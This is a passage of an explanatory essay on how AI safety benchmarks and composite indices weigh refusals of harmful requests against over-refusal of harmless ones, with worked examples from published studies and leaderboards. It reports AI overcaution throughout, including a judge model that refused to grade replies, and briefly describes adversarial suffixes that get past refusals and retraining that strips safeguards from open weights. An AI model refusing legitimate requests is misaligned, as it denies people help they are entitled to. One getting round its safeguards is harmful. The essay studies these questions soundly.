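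Real models can also be on the frontier despite often giving harmful answers. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, DeepSeek-R1-7B is on the frontier because it had the lowest over-refusal rate of all 21 models on OR-Bench, 0.26%, but it gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the harmful prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to only 0.16% of the harmful ones. Hardly anyone would accept 30 more harmful answers per hundred harmful requests to avoid about one needless refusal per two hundred harmless ones. The frontier is more useful for identifying models that are worse on both measures. Qwen-2.5-7B dominates Llama-3-8B, which refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.30% of the harmful ones, and dominates Airavata by a wide margin.

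### Why extra axes and small samples weaken it

With more axes, one model rarely dominates another. Suppose 20 models have random, unrelated scores on two axes, and we sort them by the first score. The model in third place is on the frontier only if its second score is the best among the top three, which has a chance of 1/3. In general, the model in place k has a chance of 1/k, so the expected number on the frontier is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6 models. With three axes it is 7.3, with five it is 14.2, and with ten it is 19.7 of the 20. Real scores aren't random. The frontier is smaller if good models tend to be good at everything, and larger if the axes conflict, as refusals and over-refusals often do.

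*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) compares the original Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, with six versions that received different kinds of safety training. If the axes are average safety and average reasoning, only the original and the version trained with the paper's own method are on the frontier. Adding the average over-refusal rate as a third axis puts four versions on the frontier. If each of the ten benchmarks behind these averages gets its own axis, six of the seven versions are on it.

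One of those six, the version trained with GRPO (a common reinforcement-learning method), is only barely on the frontier. It does worse than the EOPSA version on nine of the ten benchmarks, and is not dominated only because it scores 1.85 points higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. That lead is smaller than the standard deviation of its own GPQA score, which was 2.78 points over three runs.

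The more axes there are, the more likely a model is to reach the frontier by chance. If a model is slightly worse than its rival on all ten axes but has a 10% chance of scoring higher on each one through sampling error, it has a 65% chance of scoring higher on at least one, assuming the errors are independent. The rival would then no longer dominate it. Even with two axes, chance can move a refusal rate near 97% by a point, which can decide whether a model is on the frontier. An evaluator can guard against this by ignoring leads smaller than the margin of error.

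### Frontier models that no weighted average picks

If all the weights are positive, the winner under a weighted average is always on the frontier, because a model that dominated it would have a higher total. The reverse isn't true. Take three models with these refusal rates and benign answer rates: (95, 50), (70, 70) and (50, 95). None of them dominates another. If the refusal rate has weight w and the benign answer rate has weight 1 − w, their totals are:

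- 50 + 45w for the strict model
- 70 for the middle model, whatever the weights
- 95 − 45w for the permissive model

The strict model scores above 70 whenever w is above 0.44, and the permissive model does whenever w is below 0.56. At least one of them is therefore always ahead of the middle model, and at equal weights both are, with 72.5. On a graph, the middle model lies below the straight line between the two outer models, which passes through (72.5, 72.5). Optimization researchers call a frontier point like this *unsupported*, and one that wins under some set of weights *supported*. Model B from the running example is supported, since it wins when the refusal rate has between about 35% and 49% of the weight.

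The middle model scores highest under the geometric mean, with 70 against 68.9 for the other two, and under the minimum, with 70 against 50. No set of weights would make it score highest under an arithmetic mean.

A provider that sent each request at random to the strict or the permissive model would refuse 72.5% of harmful requests and answer 72.5% of harmless ones. That is better than the middle model on both measures, which is an argument for leaving the middle model out. In practice, though, someone with a harmful request could resend it until it reached the permissive model, and people with the same harmless question would get different treatment for no reason.

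### One model at many settings, or many models at one

A graph of refusals against over-refusals may show a single model at different levels of strictness, or many models, each at the setting its developer chose, with a line through the best of them. The two kinds of graph look alike, but only the single-model curve shows developers what they would have to give up to make their own model stricter. The line through many models shows what some developer has achieved. Qwen-2.5-7B's position on it shows that a model of that size can be safe on those prompts while rarely over-refusing, but the developers of Llama-3-8B can't match it just by changing how strict their model is.

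Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate a model's strictness from its judgment. They borrow signal detection theory, which psychologists use to distinguish how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The two measures are

discriminability d′ = z(refusal rate) − z(over-refusal rate)

criterion c = −½ × [z(refusal rate) + z(over-refusal rate)]

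Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model with a higher d′ is better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model with a lower c is more likely to refuse any request. Each value of d′ corresponds to one curve on the graph, and changing c moves the model along that curve. A model with a d′ of 2.4 and a c of 0.55 refuses 74% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones. Lowering c to 0.30 raises the two rates to 82% and 7%. To refuse 82% of harmful requests while keeping over-refusal at 4%, the model would need a d′ of about 2.65.

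Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's message. The average c was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing unsafe requests and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models differed in that direction. Discriminability (d′) changed much less, averaging 2.46 under the prompts that stressed answering and 2.25 under those that told the model to rely on evidence. More explicit instructions and an added rule for doubtful cases also made models more ready to refuse, without clearly improving their judgment. Most of the variation in d′ came from differences between models.

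So a developer who rewrites the system prompt mostly moves the model along its curve. The evidence is weaker for the newest models in the study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, because the researchers tested each on only 28 to 30 requests. They also drew the curves from a formula that assumes two bell curves of equal width, instead of testing each model at many settings.

We can use this distinction to judge the experiments below. If a new version dominates the old one, the curve has shifted outward, assuming that making the old version stricter or more permissive would always worsen its result on one axis. If the new version is better on one axis and worse on the other, we can't tell whether the curve has shifted without testing the old version at other settings.

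### Moving a filter's threshold

A filter with an adjustable threshold makes this easy. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put a filter in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Jev, the filtering model, scores each prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the filter blocks prompts that score at or above the threshold. They used 720 harmful prompts (520 from AdvBench and 200 from XSTest) and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. In a more elaborate setup, Qwen answers prompts with middling scores, and Jev reviews the answer before the user sees it.

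| Setup | Harmful prompts answered (%) | Harmless prompts refused or blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2 | 1.2 |
| Filter, threshold 0.50 | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| Filter, threshold 0.765 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Filter with review, first settings | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Filter with review, tuned settings | 3.9 | 4.0 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.765 to 0.50 moves the model along the curve. It stops 16 more harmful prompts and blocks 17 more harmless ones. Because the harmless set is much smaller, the share of harmful prompts stopped rises by 2.2 percentage points, while the share of harmless prompts blocked rises by 6.8.

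Adding the filter to Qwen shifts the frontier outward. Qwen alone refuses fewer harmless prompts, so the filtered system does not dominate it, but d′ rises from about 1.6 to 3.2 by Gupta and Tanwisuth's formula. The formula implies that if Qwen alone were strict enough to refuse 97.6% of the harmful prompts, it would also refuse more than 60% of the harmless ones. Unsurprisingly, a specialized filter judges requests better than such a small model does.

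The review stage is less convincing. At its first settings, it was worse than a plain filter with a threshold of 0.765, which blocked equally few harmless prompts and let fewer harmful ones through. After the researchers tuned all three of its thresholds, it let through five fewer harmful prompts out of 720 than the plain filter, but they had tuned and tested on the same prompts. When they chose the thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the other 40%, both systems answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of harmless ones, and the best settings for the system with the review stage didn't use the review at all.

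Even the plain curve depends on the prompts. At a threshold of 0.50, the system answered 0.4% of AdvBench's harmful prompts but 7.5% of XSTest's, which were harder for Jev to recognize. Answers to harmful prompts also aren't always harmful. One of the researchers read 40 such answers from the unfiltered model and found 34 harmful.

### Steering a model's refusals

*Activation steering* changes the model itself without retraining it. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers take the average activations for prompts the model should refuse and subtract the average for prompts it should answer. They add this difference, called the steering vector, to the activations while the model is running. Adding a larger multiple of the vector makes the model refuse more.

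*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated 11 such vectors from different kinds of refusal, such as refusals of dangerous requests, requests with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions and produced different styles of refusal. But increasing the steering strength of any vector raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and the trade-off was so similar across vectors that they all moved the model along nearly the same curve.

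In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) tried to move a model beyond that curve. Their method, also called OPIUM, searches for a new vector. On harmful prompts, the model's internal state should match that of the steered model, which refuses more. On harmless prompts, it should match that of the original model. They tested the method on 320 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 318 harmless prompts written to provoke refusals.

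| Model | Version | Attack success rate (%) | Harmless prompts fully answered (%) | Fully or partly answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 32.5 | 56.3 | 95.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain steering | 14.1 | 38.4 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OPIUM | 27.5 | 61.3 | 94.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 25.3 | 43.7 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain steering | 15.3 | 39.0 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OPIUM | 20.3 | 41.0 | 54.1 |

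On Qwen, plain steering more than halved the attack success rate but lowered the share of harmless prompts answered in full by 18 points. OPIUM beat the original model on both measures, which suggests that the frontier moved outward. The plainly steered model is still much safer than the OPIUM model, so OPIUM does not dominate plain steering, and a developer who cares mainly about attacks might still choose plain steering.

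Chance could also explain a good part of the shift, since each of OPIUM's two gains over the original Qwen amounts to only 16 prompts. If partial answers to harmless prompts count as well, OPIUM falls one point behind the original in helpfulness and no longer dominates it. It would still gain five points of safety for that one point of helpfulness, which looks like a very favorable trade-off.

On Llama, OPIUM seems to move the model along the curve. It loses half of plain steering's safety gain and recovers a little less than half of the lost full answers. Plain steering at about half the strength might have done just as well, but Aravindan and colleagues didn't report results at other strengths.

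### Training the model on different answers

Researchers have framed training as a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness since at least 2022, when Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and *Constitutional AI*. According to Yuan and colleagues' summary, developers handled the conflict by mixing the two training signals or changing their weights, but too much emphasis on harmlessness caused over-refusal, and too much on helpfulness led models to give dangerous details. Changing the weights mostly selects a point on the trade-off curve. Later researchers have tried to change the curve itself by training on different examples or changing what they reward.

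Sometimes a small change in the training examples is enough to reduce over-refusal. In safety training, a model typically learns from harmful requests paired with a stock apology ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and an explanation. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, removed the apology and kept the explanation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, with and without the apology. Without it, the model properly answered 71% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 39%. It complied with 2% of AdvBench's harmful prompts either way, but on another harmful set compliance rose from 2% to 6%. Average compliance across four tougher tests, many with disguised requests, was about the same, at 20% without the apology and 21% with it.

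The result fails the strict test of dominance because the model did worse on the second harmful set and on one of the tougher tests, where compliance rose from 27% to 29%. But the model gained 32 points on harmless prompts and lost only four and two points on two harmful sets, which is hard to explain by greater permissiveness alone. Kim and Kim argue that the stock sentence teaches the model to react to alarming words instead of the meaning of the request.

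OpenAI's safe-completions training changes the training goal. To explain why, Yuan and colleagues compare two wordings of the request about a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3, which had learned when to refuse, fully answered the neutral wording and flatly refused the more suspicious one. Under the new training, a refusal can earn points for usefulness if it gives reasons and offers alternatives.

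To test this, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, meant to differ only in their safety training, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained on safe completions was safer on *dual-use* prompts, meaning those that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It was slightly less safe on openly malicious prompts and about as safe on the rest. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, it scored slightly higher on harmless and dual-use prompts and more than a full point higher on malicious ones. Human reviewers, who judged a separate sample without seeing OpenAI's rules, rated 90% of its replies safe, against 87% for the other version. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

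This is an outward shift on OpenAI's axes, but those axes differ from the usual ones. A bare refusal gets 1 on the helpfulness scale, a reply with safety information gets 2, and one with concrete alternatives gets 3. The large gain on malicious requests therefore comes from better refusals and safe partial help, which neither the refusal rate nor the over-refusal rate measures. On a graph of those two rates, the new model could look less safe because it refuses less often.

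The result for dual-use prompts is stronger evidence because the model became both safer and slightly more helpful on them. But OpenAI averaged helpfulness only over safe replies, so the two averages cover somewhat different sets of prompts.

OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, although the models differ in many other ways. Its unsafe replies were also less harmful. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A yes-or-no safety score would count all these unsafe replies equally.

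*ALTSTEER* (2026) also moves away from bare refusals, using steering to make refusals more constructive without changing whether the model refuses.

### The safety tax on reasoning

Safety training can also reduce capability, the third component of many composite scores. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues was the first to study this "alignment tax". Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured it in reasoning models. They started with s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen trained to reason at length, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. In one experiment, each reply was the thought "I should not answer this question!" followed by a refusal. In the other, the replies came from the SafeChain dataset and included long reasoning. They then measured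 accuracy on three mathematics and science tests and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

| Version | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With short refusals added | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Learning to reason made the model much less safe. Training it on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but its reasoning accuracy fell below that of the original chatbot. Training it on SafeChain instead reduced accuracy far less, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the prompts. No version dominates another, so all four are on the frontier. The original chatbot is an unsupported point, meaning that it would never have the highest weighted average of accuracy and safety, because it lies below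 the straight line between the two safety-trained versions.

Training on SafeChain made a second reasoning model, LIMO, worse on both measures. Its accuracy on GPQA dropped from 49.5% to 41.4%, and its harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model, from DeepSeek, lost only one point of accuracy, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain replies, and Huang and colleagues suspected that training on familiar-looking text does less damage. They used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, and said that the loss of accuracy might differ under reinforcement learning.

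Later results support their suspicion. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, attribute part of the tax to training on text the model wouldn't have written itself. In their method, the model writes its own replies, and a frozen copy that also sees safety instructions supplies a correction for each token (a word or word fragment). Across five model sizes, this gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning than training the model to copy other answers, and the smallest models gained the most.

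Liu and colleagues refined the approach by correcting only safety-related tokens, such as those where a reply turns from complying to refusing. Qwen3-4B then resisted an average of 98.1% of harmful requests, up from 71.4%, while its average reasoning accuracy fell only from 74.7% to 74.3%. But its over-refusal rate rose from 1.2% to 6.2%. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model resisted 96.1% of harmful requests, up from 45.2%, with no loss of reasoning accuracy, but its over-refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 14.6%.

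*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. By that definition, the DeepSeek model had no safety tax, although it refuses about ten times as many harmless prompts as it did before the training.

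## What published indices put into their number

How much a change like that affects an index depends on what its publisher put into it. If a model's over-refusal rate on the harmless prompts behind five published indices rose by 13.2 points, as much as the DeepSeek model's rose, the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index would not change. The safety score on Libra-Leaderboard would fall by about half a point out of 100, HELM Safety by 1.5 points, and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index by less than 7 if its formula is an ordinary weighted average. aiXamine would show the whole rise because it reports over-refusal as a separate score. These figures are calculated from the publishers' lists of tests and formulas.

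### No credit for answering harmless requests

The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, launched its Risk Index in November 2025. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the index as the average of six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score at launch, 33.6.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, lists the scores of eight companies' leading models as of 15 May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 was first with 34.8 and Mistral Large was last with 69.3. The table gives the results for four of the eight models. The last column gives each test's effective weight, calculated from how much results vary among the seven models that took all six tests. Each test's stated weight is one sixth, or 17%.

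| Test | What raises the score | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology refusals | Answering hazardous virology questions | 42.3 | 84.0 | 43.9 | 99.5 | 28% |
| Agent Red Teaming | Giving in to misuse or planted instructions | 44.5 | 41.5 | 90.1 | 68.0 | 22% |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 17.1 | 9.9 | 48.3 | 53.8 | 21% |
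| Miscalibration | Misjudging its own accuracy on hard exam questions | 28.1 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 50.3 | 17% |
| TextQuests Harm | Harmful acts in text adventure games | 20.8 | 24.4 | 3.9 | 18.8 | 8% |
| Machiavelli | Deception in text-based games | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 | 5% |
| Average | | 34.8 | 42.3 | 47.1 | 57.7 | |

None of the six tests raises a model's score for answering a harmless request, and the one with the largest effective weight raises it for refusing. Experts chose that test's questions as ones a model should refuse, although the Future of Life Institute notes that the same knowledge is useful in beneficial research. The index therefore does not count the loss to a virologist when a model refuses a legitimate question.

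If Google put a filter in front of Gemini 3.1 Pro that blocked every message about viruses, the model's virology score would drop from 99.5 to zero. Its average, which is its score on the index, would drop from 57.7 to 41.1, moving it from sixth place to second, ahead of GPT-5.5. The filter would also block a student's question about how flu vaccines work, but this would not affect the index.

In a plain average, good results on some tests can also offset serious weaknesses on others. Grok 4.3 did almost as badly on Agent Red Teaming as DeepSeek's model, which scored 90.9, but it came third overall because it refused more than half of the virology questions and did little harm in the games.

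Missing results can also affect the ranking. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max has no Agent Red Teaming score, so its average of 56.3, just ahead of Gemini's, covers only five tests. Any score above 64.5 on the missing test would put it behind Gemini, and five of the seven models that took the test did worse than that.

Another publisher's measure of safety can produce a very different ranking. On TrustLLM, a set of benchmarks covering six aspects of trustworthiness, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Max tied for the highest safety score of the same eight models, at 0.69 out of 1, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.65. On the Risk Index, Qwen came fifth and Gemini sixth. Mistral Large came last on both.

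### Over-refusal as a small part of a safety average

Libra-Leaderboard does test for over-refusal, but gives it very little weight. Li and colleagues launched it in December 2024 with 26 models from 14 organizations. A model's safety score is the average of its results on 57 tasks, which they sort into four types:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Share of the safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Openly risky prompts | 33 | 57.9% |
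| Adversarial attacks | 18 | 31.6% |
| Conflicting or smuggled-in instructions | 4 | 7.0% |
| Over-sensitivity to harmless prompts | 2 | 3.5% |

The openly risky tasks include XSTest, even though 250 of its 450 prompts are harmless. If the AI judge gave credit for answering those 250 prompts, over-refusal makes up about 4.5% of the safety score instead of 3.5%.

Over-refusal has a small share of the score because only two of the 57 tasks measure it, but its share would be even smaller if Li and colleagues had averaged over prompts. The two over-sensitivity tasks have 1,028 prompts between them, about a quarter of one percent of the roughly 418,000 in all the tasks. Averaging by task also gives a lot of weight to large families of similar tests. Li and colleagues wrote ten of the tasks themselves by applying different tricks to risky prompts. Nine of these have exactly 4,117 prompts each,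 which suggests that they disguise the same requests in different ways. Together the ten tasks have 17.5% of the weight, five times as much as over-refusal.

A model that refused everything would still lose points on other tasks, such as TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which need an answer. But a model that over-refuses only when a prompt sounds dangerous gets a tiny penalty, which shrinks further when the distance formula factors in capability.

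An invented model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 would get a total of 68.4, based on its distance to the ideal point. If it went from answering every prompt in the two over-sensitivity tasks to refusing all of them, its safety score would fall to 76.5 and its total to 67.2. At the original scores, one more point of capability makes up for a rise of about 57 points in the over-refusal rate. The formula favors models that balance safety and capability, but it does little to favor models that balance refusing and answering, because over-refusal has so little weight in the safety average.

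The weight on over-sensitivity could also change over time. To keep developers from training on the test, Li and colleagues planned to draw a new sample of the safety datasets every quarter and publish the previous round's prompts. If a random draw kept only half of the tasks, it would have a one-in-four chance of leaving out both over-sensitivity tasks.

About a third of the other tasks also did little to separate the models, with average scores above 0.9. Even the top-ranked model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had a clear weakness in a test of whether users can extract a model's hidden instructions. That result would matter more than most of the others to a buyer whose product relies on confidential instructions, but the test is only one of 57 tasks.

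HELM Safety, an index from Stanford University, gives over-refusal roughly three times as much weight. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, average five benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer:

- *BBQ* asks multiple-choice questions that reveal social bias.
- *SimpleSafetyTests* has 100 blunt requests for plainly harmful help.
- *HarmBench* contributes 321 harmful prompts.
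- *Anthropic Red Team* draws on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies.
- *XSTest* mixes harmless and harmful prompts.

Only XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, checks whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest makes up one fifth of the mean, and 250 of its 450 prompts are harmless, so those prompts make up 11.1% of the mean (1/5 × 250/450).

That is enough to notice but too little to rule out a model like D. Suppose D gets 95% on BBQ and refuses every prompt in the other four benchmarks. It gets full marks on three of them and 0.44 on XSTest, where refusing is correct only for the 200 harmful prompts, so its total is 0.88. A model with the same BBQ result that answered every harmless prompt would have to respond safely to at least 84% of the harmful ones to match D's total.

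Over-refusal's effective weight among leading models is probably below 11%. Stanford AIMS Lab marks XSTest, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team as saturated. Its pages for the last two use results for 81 models from a later version of HELM Safety. That leaves BBQ and HarmBench to separate the strongest models, and neither measures over-refusal.

The mean also gives little information about how well models resist attacks. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on a harder version of HarmBench, in which an automated method had added strings of apparent gibberish to the prompts to get past the models' refusals. Scores fell by 26% on average, GPT-4 Turbo dropped from third to sixth, and Llama 3 8B rose from sixth to third. Only these nine models were tested on the harder version, so its scores can't be part of a mean that ranks all 24 models in the first release.

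Over-refusal also affected the models used as judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the highest-ranked model in the first release, often refused to grade other models' harmful replies. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried it on one weak model's HarmBench replies, it graded only 73% of them, whereas GPT-4o graded them all. They chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges and averaged their scores. An evaluator who used Claude and left out the ungraded replies could have removed some of the worst ones and made the weak model look safer.

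When one index feeds into another, over-refusal can end up with very little weight. The Future of Life Institute uses HELM Safety and the Risk Index in its company grades, as two of the nine indicators in Current Harms, one of six domains. If every domain and indicator had equal weight, over-refusal as measured by HELM Safety would account for about 0.2% of a company's grade. Outsiders cannot calculate the true share, because the seven reviewers choose their own weights when grading the domains and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Over-refusal's small share matters less here than it would in an index of models, since most of the 37 indicators concern what companies do, such as how they protect whistleblowers.

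### Over-refusal with a score of its own

aiXamine, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, treats over-refusal as a subject in its own right. Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025), in *aiXamine*, sort more than 40 tests into eight groups, which they call services. Over-refusal is one, next to services such as safety alignment, hallucination, privacy and code security. Each service gets an average of its own tests, and users get a report with all eight results.

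The over-refusal service has four tests (OKTest, OR-Bench, XSTest and WildGuard) with 3,090 prompts in total. A model that refused everything would do very well in the safety alignment service, where passing usually means declining a harmful request, and very badly in the over-refusal service, and readers would see both results side by side. An equal average of the eight services would give over-refusal 12.5% of the weight, close to its share in HELM Safety, and would hide the difference between the two results.

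Deniz and colleagues can also score the same kind of reply differently because they keep the services separate. A reply stating that the model lacks the information to answer passes in the hallucination service, where the danger is a made-up answer, but fails in the over-refusal service, where the question was harmless and the user wanted help. Both rules are sensible, but if the two services were averaged, a point gained for admitting ignorance would cancel a point lost for being unhelpful.

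Detailed results for some of the best-known models show weaknesses that their overall rankings hide. Gemini 2.0 ranked highly overall but was poor at protecting personal information, especially when its standing instructions contained no privacy policy. Grok 3 also ranked highly but promoted certain political positions where Deniz and colleagues expected neutrality. A hospital concerned about privacy and a newspaper concerned about political neutrality could reasonably draw opposite conclusions about which model to use.

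Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index, the newest of the five, on 1 December 2026 and lists 56 models. The index has only two main components, a refusal rate on harmful requests and a compliance rate on harmless requests about the same types of harm, so over-refusal gets more weight than in any of the averages above. The compliance rate corresponds to the benign answer rate. The firm calculates both rates from versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) and its own test, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks.

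The score is a "refusal-weighted mean" of the two rates, so refusals count for more than half. How much more makes a difference, as the invented models show. If the formula is an arithmetic mean and the refusal rate has weight w, the scores are:

- A: 55 + 43w
- B: 85, whatever the weight
- C: 97 − 37w
- D: 100w

B ranks first if refusals have between 50% and 70% of the weight, and A ranks first from there to about 96%. D doesn't rank first at any plausible weight, but above 71% it ranks above the permissive model C. The phrase "refusal-weighted mean" could also describe a weighted harmonic mean, which would give D a score of zero at every weight.

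Safety training would raise the score of the DeepSeek model from the safety-tax experiments under any arithmetic mean of this kind. If resisting harmful requests counts as refusing them, the gain would be about 19 points or more, even after the loss on harmless requests. Most buyers would probably agree that the model got better and disagree only about how much.

Artificial Analysis says it gives refusals extra weight because it tests "near universally condemned harms with no legitimate use". It developed a wider list of risks with Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies, and the examples now in scope are offensive cyber operations, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives. It left out subjects where people disagree about the right response, such as bias and manipulation, and subjects that depend heavily on context, such as data privacy.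 It plans to add deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in later versions.

Choosing harms that hardly anyone disputes makes the index easier to defend. Several of the partners build AI models themselves, and this choice leaves them less room to define safety in their favor.

But a buyer can learn little from the index about the cases where careful judgment matters most. Its list covers harms with no legitimate use, so it mostly excludes the dual-use requests that OpenAI designed its safe-completions training to handle. Even on openly harmful requests, the score of a model trained this way depends on what the judge counts as a refusal.

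The Safety Index and the Risk Index have little in common. Models score higher on both for refusing dangerous biology questions and resisting attacks, but half the Risk Index's stated weight goes to lying, deception and overconfidence, which the Safety Index doesn't cover yet. A model could lie readily under pressure and still do very well on the Safety Index.

### A hosted product against bare weights

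Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, with any filters the developer has added. It runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines without any safety classifier. This is meant to reflect what a determined attacker could do. An attacker can run an open-weight model without the filter, but can't remove the filter from a service that OpenAI or Google runs.

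This is a fair measure of what an attacker can get, but it is easily misread as a comparison of how well developers trained their models, because much of a closed model's score may come from its filter. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment, an equally weighted mean of the refusal rate and the benign answer rate is 62.8 for the small Qwen model alone and 93.4 with a filter at a threshold of 0.50. Giving refusals more weight would widen the gap. A leading model probably gains much less from a filter, but the same model could still get very different scores depending on whether a company sold access to it or released its weights for free.

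Unlike an attacker, a bank might run an open-weight model behind its own filter. The index score is the right figure for the risk the model's release poses to the public, but it probably understates how safe the bank's chatbot would be. Artificial Analysis also publishes a separate ranking of open-weight models, and comparisons within it avoid this problem because every model in it runs without a filter.

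The test may also overrate the safety of open-weight models, because an attacker who has the weights can do more than leave out a filter. The Future of Life Institute warns that users of downloadable models can change the model itself and potentially disable all its protections. It found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the leading models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, all of which are free to download. A high score shows that such a model refuses harmful requests as released, but an attacker might soon remove those refusals by retraining it.

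### Where capability comes in

Libra-Leaderboard is the only one of the five that includes capability in its total. The Center for AI Safety publishes separate capability indices for text and for images, with five benchmarks each. When it launched them, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on both but ninth on the Risk Index, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second place on capability and ranked first on the Risk Index. Their order in a merged score would have depended on how much weight it gave to capability relative to risk.

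aiXamine has no service for capability, but some capability gets in anyway. Its hallucination service includes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions about little-known facts, and a model that knows more has a clear advantage there. HELM Safety has no capability component.

Artificial Analysis plots its Safety Index against its Intelligence Index, with one on each axis. The second is also a composite, and Artificial Analysis gives its weights in full. Version 5.0 has nine tests in four categories, and each category gets 25%:

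| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

This capability score includes a few safety-related rules. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task if the model breaks one of its guardrails. A third of AA-Omniscience's weight goes to how rarely a model makes things up. Over-refusal would also lower the score if a model declined a legitimate programming task because the task looked like hacking. So the two axes overlap slightly, though the Intelligence Index still mainly tests difficult work.

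With two axes, readers can decide how much safety they would give up for capability, but they can't decide how to weigh refusals against over-refusals, because Artificial Analysis has already fixed that trade-off inside the Safety Index. A second graph, which plots the refusal rate alone against intelligence, helps somewhat by showing whether a model's high Safety Index score comes mainly from refusing.

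One benefit of merging the two rates is that it can leave fewer models on the Pareto frontier. Model D was on the frontier when each rate had its own axis. If the rates are merged into one safety score, using an arithmetic mean with 60% of the weight on refusals, D scores 60 for safety and 80 for capability, while A scores 80.8 and 80. A now dominates D, so a buyer can rule D out. The other three models remain on the frontier, with B the safest and C the most capable.

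### The five indices side by side

The percentages for over-refusal are stated weights, not effective ones, worked out from the lists of tests and formulas.

| Index | What goes in | How the parts combine | Weight of over-refusal | Capability | What the total can't register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Risk Index | Six tests of refusals, attacks, lying, miscalibration and harm in games | Plain average from 0 to 100, lower is safer | None | Separate indices for text and images | Refusals of harmless requests |
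| Libra-Leaderboard | 57 safety tasks and a capability score | Average of the safety tasks, then distance to the ideal point | 3.5% to 4.5% of the safety score | Merged into the total | Whether a high safety score comes with heavy over-refusal |
| HELM Safety | Five benchmarks | Plain average from 0 to 1, higher is safer | 11.1% | None | Resistance to automated attacks, and most differences in over-refusal among strong models |
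| aiXamine | More than 40 tests in eight services | Average within each service | A separate score | None as such, though factual knowledge helps | No total: readers weigh the services themselves |
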